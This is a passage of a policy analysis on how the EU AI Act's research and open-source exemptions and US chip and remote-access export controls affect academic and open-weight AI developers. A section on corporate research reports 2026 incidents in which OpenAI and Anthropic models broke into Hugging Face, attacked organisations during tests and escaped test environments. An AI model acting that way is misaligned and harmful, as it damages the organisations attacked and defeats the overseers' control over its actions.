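Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service. Unlike Article 2(6), it covers commercial product development, but only until release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excepts models still in research or prototyping. Pistillo notes that nobody has settled which stages qualify. The exclusion might cover everything up to release, including the main training run and later fine-tuning, or only part of that work.

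The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission soon afterwards if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A large public project that planned to release such a model would therefore have to deal with the regulator months before releasing it.

Article 2(8) also doesn't cover real-world tests of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. The legal duties for these systems don't depend on training compute. Wernick and Meding warn that adding a user interface to a model, as researchers do for an online demonstration, can turn it into an AI system. Researchers could therefore take on duties for a small academic model, however little compute they used to train it.

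### What the open-source exemption removes

The Act's open-source exemption assumes that a developer has placed a general-purpose model on the market, and then removes three duties:

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities
- preparing documentation for businesses that build on the model
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

The Commission reasons that people can examine an open model and that open models help research and the economy. Developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because people can learn little from a model's weights about where its data came from. The copyright policy may be the harder requirement for a university, because it must include a way to find and respect notices from rights holders who refuse to let others mine their work.

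To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, although it may contain proportionate safety restrictions. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. Many open-weight models are therefore not exempt. Unlike stricter definitions of open source, the exemption doesn't require developers to release their training code or data.

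To qualify for the open-source exemption, developers must not make money from access to the model. The Commission counts a model as monetised if academics get it free while companies pay, or if it is available only on a website that shows paid advertisements. According to Freshfields, developers may still sell optional extras, such as support, alongside a free model.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then takes on safety duties as well as the documentation duties from which its smaller models were exempt. Openness can substitute for documentation because both let outsiders see how a model works, but it can't substitute for testing the model for dangerous abilities or reducing the risks found. The developer also can't withdraw the weights once they are public.

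An academic project just above the threshold would have a reasonable chance of being released from the duties by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced current ones. The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold, and the largest known training run used about fifty times the threshold amount of compute. But the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so the project would still need to have its testing and security ready.

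### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, left all of these exemptions in place. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the two research exclusions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the wording of Article 2(6) is unchanged. The articles on general-purpose models and systemic risk also stayed the same, except for a change to how the Commission assesses codes of practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show compliance. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026 and did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to a summary on Mondaq.

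Academics who build high-risk systems have more time to comply, since most of the duties for those systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028. The regulation also extended some relief for small companies, such as simpler documentation for high-risk systems, to firms with up to 749 employees. Wernick and Meding had asked for public research institutions to receive the same support as small companies and for a clear freedom to publish research models, but the amended Article 2 does not include that freedom. The Commission notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* acknowledges requests for clearer guidance on both research exclusions.

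### The same model under three kinds of release

Suppose a university trains a text model with 8 billion parameters on 10.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 350,000 H100-hours, or $1 million to $1.8 million at 2026 prices. The model is five times above the lower EU threshold and far below the upper one. On the Commission's reading of the Act, the university's duties depend on what it does next:

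| Duty | Posted under a free licence | Posted under a research-only licence | Not released, used only for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | No |
| Documentation for businesses | No | Yes | No |
| EU representative, if the university is outside the EU | No | Yes | No |

The research-only licence produces the most duties, which is an odd result for a law meant to protect research. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to share models for research purposes only and to make anyone who downloads one agree to that, because this strengthens the case that the Act doesn't apply at all. They concede that the advice works poorly for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines the Commission published a month later, the same restriction disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption.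 A university that follows the advice may have no duties if a court accepts that the model is purely scientific, or all the duties in the table if it doesn't. With a free licence, the university knows that it has at most two duties.

The extra burden might be smaller in practice than the table suggests. The documentation for businesses is for companies that intend to build on the model, and few could lawfully do so under a research-only licence. Developers would still have to produce the technical documentation, and a university in, say, Canada would still have to pay for a representative. That university could instead clearly prohibit distribution and use in the EU, and a company that ignored the prohibition and put the model into a European product would then become responsible for it. But European researchers would lose access, and the licence would no longer be free.

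If the university does not release the model, it is exempt from the duties only while it uses the model for research. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when its developer uses it for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU. A university that built an applicant-screening tool on its own model could therefore become a provider without publishing anything.

When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, so a university that coordinates hundreds of volunteers may be responsible for data that other people collected.

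### New York's exclusion for universities

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of "large developers" to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. This avoids some of the EU's problems, because a university doesn't have to show that research is a model's sole purpose, and publishing the model would probably count as academic work. But the exclusion wouldn't cover Ai2, which isn't a college or university, and a university that sold access to a model would probably lose the exclusion for that activity.

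The legislature later redefined large developers by revenue, so the 2025 wording isn't a reliable guide to the amended law. The change makes an exclusion for universities more useful in principle, since the largest take in more than $500 million a year. Such an exclusion has little effect for now, because no university is known to have trained a model large enough for the law to cover.

Other American bills and laws address universities less directly. The FRONTIER Act has no exception for them in its lowest tier. SB 1047 arguably excluded government bodies, but that wording would not have exempted private universities such as Stanford. The heaviest duties in SB 53, California's current law, apply only to developers with high revenue, so they do not require a definition of research.

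### Companies do research too

The main objection to research exemptions is that the developers legislators most want to regulate could use them. A leading AI company can describe almost any unreleased model as a research model. The exemption in Article 2(6) doesn't depend on who employs the researchers, and the preamble to the EU's data protection law expressly counts privately funded and applied work as scientific research. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would accept the work of a unit such as Google Health as scientific in some circumstances. They want academics to be free to publish without letting companies avoid their duties.

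This problem became a practical dispute in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, by OpenAI's account, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies briefed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission requested more information in October. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission officially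 confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

On one reading, the Act doesn't cover general-purpose models that a company keeps in-house. Article 2 applies to AI systems that a developer places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a developer places them on the market. The preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers similarly argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing.

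Pistillo sets out the opposite reading. A model can do little by itself, so a company that wants to use one internally connects it to software, data and tools, which makes it part of an AI system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. According to the preamble, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that under the first reading, the Act would perversely cover companies' weaker internal systems but not their strongest models.

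The preamble's exemption for purely internal processes is the main difficulty for Pistillo's reading. The outcome may depend on whether a model that helps design a company's next product is "essential" to providing that product. A university that uses a model to write papers would qualify for the exemption, but a leading AI company might well not.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a position between the two, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This makes practical sense but is hard to find in the text of the law, since a developer whose model escapes hasn't supplied it to anyone.

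The Commission has a stronger case where a company sells the model involved. It considers a model's life to begin with the main training run, and developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks throughout that life. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument could apply to tests of a model that reaches customers, but it would be much harder to make about a research model that OpenAI never releases.

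Either reading could hurt universities. The narrow reading leaves their unpublished work unregulated, but it does the same for the most capable corporate models as long as they stay in-house, which could give legislators a reason to cut back the research exclusions. Under the broad reading, a university that ran a campus assistant on its own general-purpose model might become a provider.

### Narrower exemptions and what they cost

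Legislators could stop companies from using a research exemption by defining research more narrowly. Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from research aimed at developing a product or process. Scientific research must use less than one tonne of a substance a year, under conditions that limit people's exposure to it. A similar rule for AI might exempt work that is small in scale, carefully controlled and not meant to improve a product. His two examples are training models with deliberate flaws to study how those flaws arise, and working out how a model's internal computations produce its answers.

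Such a test would exclude much ordinary computer science. Pistillo classes better use of GPUs as product-oriented, but Khandelwal and colleagues studied this to help academics train models on the few chips they have. Research into better mixtures of training data, such as *LinMix*, could fail the test for the same reason. A limit on scale has its own problems. Pistillo points out that some clearly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, are enormous, and that the data protection law sets no limit on the size of research. But he warns that a test based on purpose alone would be unclear, because a general discovery about learning may end up in the next commercial model.

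Limiting an exemption to universities would stop a company from qualifying by calling its laboratory a research institute. The company could still pay a university to train a model, so legislators would need rules on who may own or sell the result. Those rules would complicate honest partnerships between academics and companies. Independent researchers and nonprofits would have to find a university partner or comply with the law in full.

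Another option is to exempt research only if it is secure, for example if a laboratory isolates its experiments and strictly controls who can copy the weights. This addresses the danger more directly than basing the exemption on which institution does the research. The security requirements would be expensive for universities, whose clusters often serve many departments and visiting researchers, and they would rule out open release. They might also be less effective than they appear, since the agents in the 2026 incidents got out of test environments run by two of the world's best-funded laboratories.

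Size tests burden academics least. SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, so they can't avoid that duty by calling a model research. A university far below 10^26 operations doesn't have to prove anything to be exempt, but neither does a small developer with a dangerous model. A size test also has to be updated as public projects grow.

None of these designs settles whether academics may publish. Wernick and Meding suggest letting them publish under a label such as "pre-compliant research publication", which would warn users that nobody had yet checked the model against the Act. The label would spare researchers most of the paperwork, but a business building on the model would still need information about how it was trained, which often only the university could provide.

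## Who is reached by controls on chips and rented computing

US export controls, unlike most duties in the EU's AI Act, can affect a researcher who never releases a model. These controls depend mainly on where the chips are going and where the organisation using them has its headquarters.

### From selling chips to renting them out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also required a licence for chips sent to other countries for an entity headquartered in China.

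It was unclear whether the export controls on chips also covered renting them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. Direct sales to China became somewhat easier in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider applications for some chips case by case.

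BIS addressed rented computing in an interim final rule on "remote access", which has been in force since 19 November 2026 and is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A sender who is aware of a high probability that it does so also counts as knowing. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's computing power, added up across the chips in a group. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

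The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips lawfully and later began renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though nobody had moved the chips. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

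The rule doesn't cover American universities that use computers in the United States. A chip in a US data centre hasn't been exported, so according to National Law Review, the rule doesn't cover computing rented from that data centre either.

Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS already has all the authority the new rule relies on.

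### What 12 million TPP amounts to

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the operations it can perform, in trillions per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 working in 16-bit arithmetic, that gives about 989 × 16, or 15,800. National Law Review uses the slightly more exact figure of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s could perform this much training compute in a year:

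758 chips × 8,760 hours × (1.42 × 10^18) FLOP per hour ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is nearly 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's systemic-risk duties begin. Renting the chips for the year would cost $19 million to $34 million at 2026 prices. The chips could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, so the limit still allows serious model development.

The limit allows fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. By National Law Review's figures, a data centre would exceed it with 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The B300's high TPP probably comes from very low-precision arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. At the speed Ai2's engineers measured in training, 222 B300s would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, roughly a third less than the 758 H100s.

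Ordinary university hardware is far below the limit. The figures in this table assume that each GH200 used for Apertus counts the same as an H100:

| Chips | Total TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four H100s | 63,000 | 0.5% |
| One server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 1% |
| Princeton's 300 H100s | 4.7 million | 40% |
| 1,024 H100s, used for Olmo 3 | 16 million | 135% |
| 4,096 GH200s, used for Apertus | 65 million | 540% |

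The comparison shows how much a Chinese research group could rent. Only access given to covered companies counts towards the limit, so the comparison doesn't show that the Swiss supercomputing centre is over it. A European university could run thousands of chips for its own staff without coming near the limit.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each of a data centre's Chinese customers separately or to all of them together. The difference matters a great deal to small customers. A laboratory renting one eight-chip server would be far below the limit on its own, but 95 such laboratories would together exceed it. If the limit applies to all of them together, a data centre operator that wanted to avoid applying for a licence would have a fixed amount of computing to share among its Chinese customers, and would probably prefer one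 large company to dozens of small laboratories.

### Whether a university is a "company"

Most published legal summaries, including Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describe the covered customers as "companies". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) uses the broader word "entities", and includes those that people or organisations in China own or control. A public university isn't a company in ordinary English, and BIS used "entity" in its 2023 rule, so there is a reasonable argument that the new limit leaves Chinese universities out. A cautious data centre operator is unlikely to rely on that argument, because the rule is meant to stop China from getting around the controls on chip sales, and the operator is the one that faces penalties if it guesses wrong.

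The 2023 rule may be the bigger obstacle for a university, because a university is plainly an "entity". BIS now interprets that rule as covering chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese entity is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that the rule has always meant this and advises anyone who broke it to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable.

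This test depends on the customer's share of the data centre. If a small cloud company in Thailand had bought 16 H100s mainly to serve one Chinese university, the seller would have needed a licence on BIS's reading, even though the chips would amount to only 2% of the 12-million limit.

These rules depend much more on where an organisation is headquartered than on its users' nationality. A Chinese doctoral student who uses a German university's computing doesn't make the university a covered customer, because it is based in Germany. If universities count as companies and the home campus counts as the parent, a foreign branch of a Chinese university, such as Xiamen University Malaysia, would be covered wherever it rented its chips.

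The rule has no exception for research. The only notable exception, according to WilmerHale, is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. The system must do nothing else and can't generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Europe to recommend products, but a supplier would need a licence to rent the same chips to a Chinese biotechnology company for predicting protein structures. BIS will decide such licence applications case by case.

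### Open-weight developers outside China

The rule also applies when a data centre serves Chinese companies indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble covers a data centre whose customer is not from a listed country but is training AI models for a Chinese company or "providing" them to one. The rule calls these "super intelligence" models.

This wording could create difficulties for open-weight developers, because Chinese companies can download their models. On a literal reading, a European data centre that hosts the training of an open model on 1,000 H100s could be providing computing for a Chinese company. Apertus was trained in Switzerland on about four times as many chips. BIS probably meant developers that supply a particular Chinese customer, and US export law generally doesn't restrict published information. But a nervous chip supplier might still ask for a promise that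 no Chinese company will receive the model, which a developer that publishes its weights can't give.

Joint projects with Chinese companies carry a more obvious risk. Under the preamble's wording, a university that trains a model with such a company is "participating" in the training, and its data centre would have to find out whether the work exceeds the limit.

### The licence for five countries

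The same rule introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United States considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to prohibited buyers. The requirement applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. It also covers transfers within each country, so a Brazilian company that wanted to give its old H100s to a university would need a licence.

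Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. The National University of Singapore therefore needs a licence to receive a server that the Singapore branch of an American company can receive without one. BIS will judge applications by their effect on US security and foreign policy, by how well the country runs its own export controls, and by how closely it works with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026); a university has no control over the last two.

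Local universities are clearly at a disadvantage to American companies in the same city. They are less clearly at a disadvantage to local companies, which need the same licence but can usually cope better with paperwork and delay. By early December, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time to show how long BIS takes to approve licences or how often it refuses them.

Universities in the five countries can still rent chips from American cloud companies with data centres nearby, because those companies are exempt from the import licence. But at Khandelwal and colleagues' prices, long-term rental costs more than three times as much as buying. A rule that makes buying harder but not renting pushes universities towards the more expensive option and makes them more dependent on the companies that already own most of the world's AI computing.

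Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates have their own licence requirement, with an exception for transactions in which only preapproved organisations take part. MBZUAI, the university in Abu Dhabi, will therefore depend on licences for new chips unless its suppliers and data centres are preapproved. Exporters already needed licences for most Middle Eastern countries before the new rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

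### The AI Diffusion Rule and its exception for small orders

BIS had earlier planned something much broader. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence for advanced chips sent almost anywhere. It divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Britain, could import as many chips as they liked.
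- For China and other countries under an arms embargo, officials would normally refuse a licence.
- Every other country received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes.

The third group included all five countries that now face the new licence, but the Diffusion Rule would hardly have affected universities there. Its exception for small orders allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, or more than five times Princeton's 2024 purchase. The 2026 rule sounds less strict, but it abolished the exception, so a Brazilian university now needs a licence to buy even one H100.

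Universities in many other countries do better under the new rule. Poland, for example, wasn't among the 18 favoured allies, so a Polish supercomputing centre might have needed more chips than the exception allowed and had to draw on the national allocation. The 2026 rule doesn't require a licence just because chips are going to Poland.

The older figure of 26.9 million TPP measured how many chips a buyer could receive in a year, while the new limit of 12 million measures how much computing a data centre provides to Chinese and other covered companies at any one time. Several law firms compare the two and conclude that BIS has become stricter, but the figures are only loosely comparable. For a university outside China, the loss of the small-order exception matters far more than the difference between the two numbers.

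BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The delay left exporters unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned organisations still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

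### Checking who the customer is

Enforcing a limit on Chinese customers requires data centres to know who their customers are. The November rule puts pressure on data centres through their suppliers. Before shipping chips, a supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem first. Because indirect service also counts, a data centre may have to ask what its customers do for their own clients.

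A university that rents chips abroad should find the question about ownership easy to answer, but questions about collaborators may be harder. A volunteer project on the scale of BigScience couldn't readily list everyone's employer or everyone who will use the finished model. A data centre might turn away a small customer whose answers are this complicated, though the rule doesn't require it to.

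An earlier US proposal would have reached individual researchers more directly. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check would have applied to a foreign professor with a small account as well as to a large company. The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports. The identity checks also rested on a 2021 order, which he left in place.

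The 2024 proposal would have placed a small burden on every foreign customer of an American cloud company. The 2026 rule places a heavier burden on overseas data centres and their suppliers, but a data centre with no Chinese customers mainly has to show that it has none. The 2026 rule is probably less trouble for most academics outside China, unless data centres respond by avoiding anyone with Chinese connections.

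### Foreign students and published research

Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists emails, computer access, training sessions, conference presentations and facility tours among the ways this can happen. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

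Most AI research doesn't involve such a disclosure. A Chinese student who fine-tunes a model on an American university's H100s generally learns nothing about how to design or manufacture the chips. The risk is greater in a laboratory that designs AI chips, particularly if it works with a manufacturer's confidential plans.

US export regulations also protect academics, because they don't cover published information or the results of basic and applied research that scientists are free to publish and intend to. A paper on a faster way to train language models therefore needs no licence, whoever reads it. Researchers can lose this protection if they accept a sponsor's restrictions on what they may publish, so a partnership that gives a university free computing may also subject its research to export controls. The protection doesn't extend to equipment. A university that sends a server to a partner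 in Indonesia needs a licence even if they plan to publish all the resulting research.

Complying takes some effort even for institutions that rarely export anything. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, sent its researchers a notice about the chip controls, asking them to be "mindful of any red flags" in their dealings with others and to contact its export office when necessary. A small college may not have such an office.

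### Controls on the models themselves

The Diffusion Rule also restricted the export of model weights, but only for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. Open-weight models were exempt at any size. No academic model was near the threshold, so the restriction wouldn't have affected universities' own work. It would have given the largest developers a small reason to publish their weights, since they needed a licence or an exception to export a closed model but not an open one. This rule doesn't support the fear that compute governance discourages open release. BIS never enforced the restriction, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

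Controls on closed models can nevertheless interrupt academic work. In June 2026, government controls briefly removed public access to two Anthropic models. A researcher working with downloaded weights could have carried on, but one halfway through an experiment on either Anthropic model would have had to wait or start again with another model, because answers from different models aren't interchangeable.

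## What happened to researchers and open-weight developers under the chip controls

The US controls on chip sales to China date from October 2022 and have a longer record than any other rule about computing power. For most of that time they did not restrict buyers in America, Europe or Japan, so they come close to a natural experiment on what happens when researchers lose access to the best chips. An early Science|Business report, *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science*, predicted that AI researchers outside the military would suffer first. Few studies have tested that prediction, and the closest don't compare Chinese universities with Chinese companies before and after the controls.

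### Publications, topics and hardware

China accounted for 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 41 of those of 2024, according to Stanford HAI figures summarised by United Nations University. But the rise began before the controls. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), Chinese AI papers overtook American ones in average citations around 2019. These figures can't isolate the effect of the controls, because they compare China only with the rest of the world, which differs from it in far more than chip supply. Chinese research might have grown faster without the controls.

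Citations are also a poor measure of lost computing power, because a group could lose many of its chips and still write papers that people cite. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* ranks language-research papers by the GPU capability they report. The top fifth had 84% to 90% of the capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined whether research topics changed. They counted AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 on getting by with less hardware, such as by compressing models, fine-tuning them with less compute or running them on phones. For each quarter they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count, then compared the result with the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls. The Chinese count rose relative to the American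 count.

The study's main problem is that it compares the number of efficiency papers instead of their share of all AI papers. Suppose each country starts with 100 efficiency papers out of 1,000 AI papers. If Chinese output doubles and American output grows by half, China publishes 200 efficiency papers and the United States 150. The measure rises by 50, although efficiency still makes up a tenth of each country's research. The data also include only three quarters from before the controls, too few to reveal an earlier trend. The paper also gives two different baseline quarters, one of them in 2020, before its data begin.

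Jin and colleagues also studied GitHub, where developers "fork" a project by copying it into their own account. They examined the five weeks around each of four US policy events: three export-control rules and the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidises American chipmaking. They compared Chinese with American developers, and language-model projects with other projects. Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 among developers they counted as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they counted as American. The difference is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks.

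Jin and colleagues inferred a developer's country from the time of day. They assigned every fork before 18:00 to China, which covers 18 of the 24 hours. GitHub normally records times in UTC, so the Chinese group probably includes forks from most of the European working day and the American morning. The last of the four time windows also includes the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, which would have attracted developers regardless of U.S. policy. Jin and colleagues have since wisely removed the causal claim from the paper's title, which was previously *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*.

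The hardware named in papers gives little sign of a general shortage among published researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that 30.4% of papers involving China fall in the top fifth for GPU capability in their year, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. This is the highest share of any country. But the figure pools papers from 2020 to 2025, so it can't show a change after 2022, and it mixes universities with companies such as Alibaba.

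It also rests on the 38.5% of papers that give both the type and number of GPUs. Reporting is even rarer in research on foundation models, where Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only about 17% of papers. A Chinese laboratory with chips it wasn't supposed to have would have good reason not to report them.

Even complete reporting could leave out a handicap. After the first controls, Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), they were basically identical to the A100 and H100 but moved data in and out more slowly. The capability measure multiplies the number of chips by their rated arithmetic speed, so it does not reflect slow connections, which matter most when many chips work on one model.

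The effect on universities may also be delayed. The A100 was the most common chip in language-research papers from 2023 to 2025, so a Chinese department that bought A100s before October 2022 could keep up with ordinary academic work for several years. It would start to fall behind only as other researchers moved to newer chips.

A study of an earlier American policy, the China Initiative of 2018, has a better design. The initiative made it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the policy cut the first group's yearly citations by 6%. A similar study of the chip controls could compare Chinese groups that relied on data-centre GPUs before 2022 with groups that didn't. It would also have to account for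 the China Initiative, since a researcher may have lost American co-authors as well as chips.

### DeepSeek's chips and methods

Much of the debate centers on a few Chinese companies. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, half as many chips as Swiss public institutions used for Apertus. DeepSeek probably bought them lawfully. Swanson and Tobin explain in *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that the United States took about a year to ban the H800, and that Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his business had at least 10,000 A100s by 2021.

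DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence about a control with a large gap. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told Swanson and Tobin that an earlier ban on the H800 would have made the model harder to produce. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to American AI companies, said DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 H100s. He offered no proof, and Swanson and Tobin report no evidence that DeepSeek used smuggled chips.

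DeepSeek's report on V3 describes several ways of saving computing power. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, training a model that used all its parameters would take about 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data.

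DeepSeek's scheduling is the best evidence that the controls shaped its research, because it deals with the H800's particular weakness. The mixture-of-experts design is weaker evidence, because American developers use it too and it saves money however many chips a company can buy.

### Moonshot and the loss of rented chips

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the open-weight Kimi models, depends on chips abroad. It rents its training compute and prefers overseas suppliers, according to a person with knowledge of its operations quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026 in The Business Times. If Moonshot lost all of that overseas access, it expects the usual six months between major releases to grow to twelve or more. The same person estimated that the next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around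 the middle of 2027.

The six-month gap is based on Moonshot's releases of Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The doubling is an anonymous source's worst-case forecast. The November rule requires a licence only above its limit, so Moonshot may keep some of its access. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

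Chinese developers also face delays because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times' sources blame those blocks for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, the next flagship of Moonshot's rival Zhipu (also called Z.AI), which missed its planned November release. The new rule could push it into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the blocks to slow updates to existing models, and the loss of rented computing to slow the large training runs behind new ones. The two effects will be hard to separate from release dates alone.

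American officials dispute that Moonshot has had to manage with few chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that it had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had more computing power in Thailand, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. If he is right, Kimi K3 owes less to ingenuity under scarcity than its admirers think. He made the allegation while the Trump administration was threatening the company with sanctions. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, but it too has an interest in its account.

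### Whether scarcity slowed developers or made them efficient

The evidence that chip scarcity slowed Chinese companies is clearest for running models, which takes chips for as long as people use them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections in mid-2025. Moonshot complained publicly that Kimi K2 was slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problems. The historian Chris Miller similarly argues in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that the controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from producing competitive models but may make it harder to offer them to many users.

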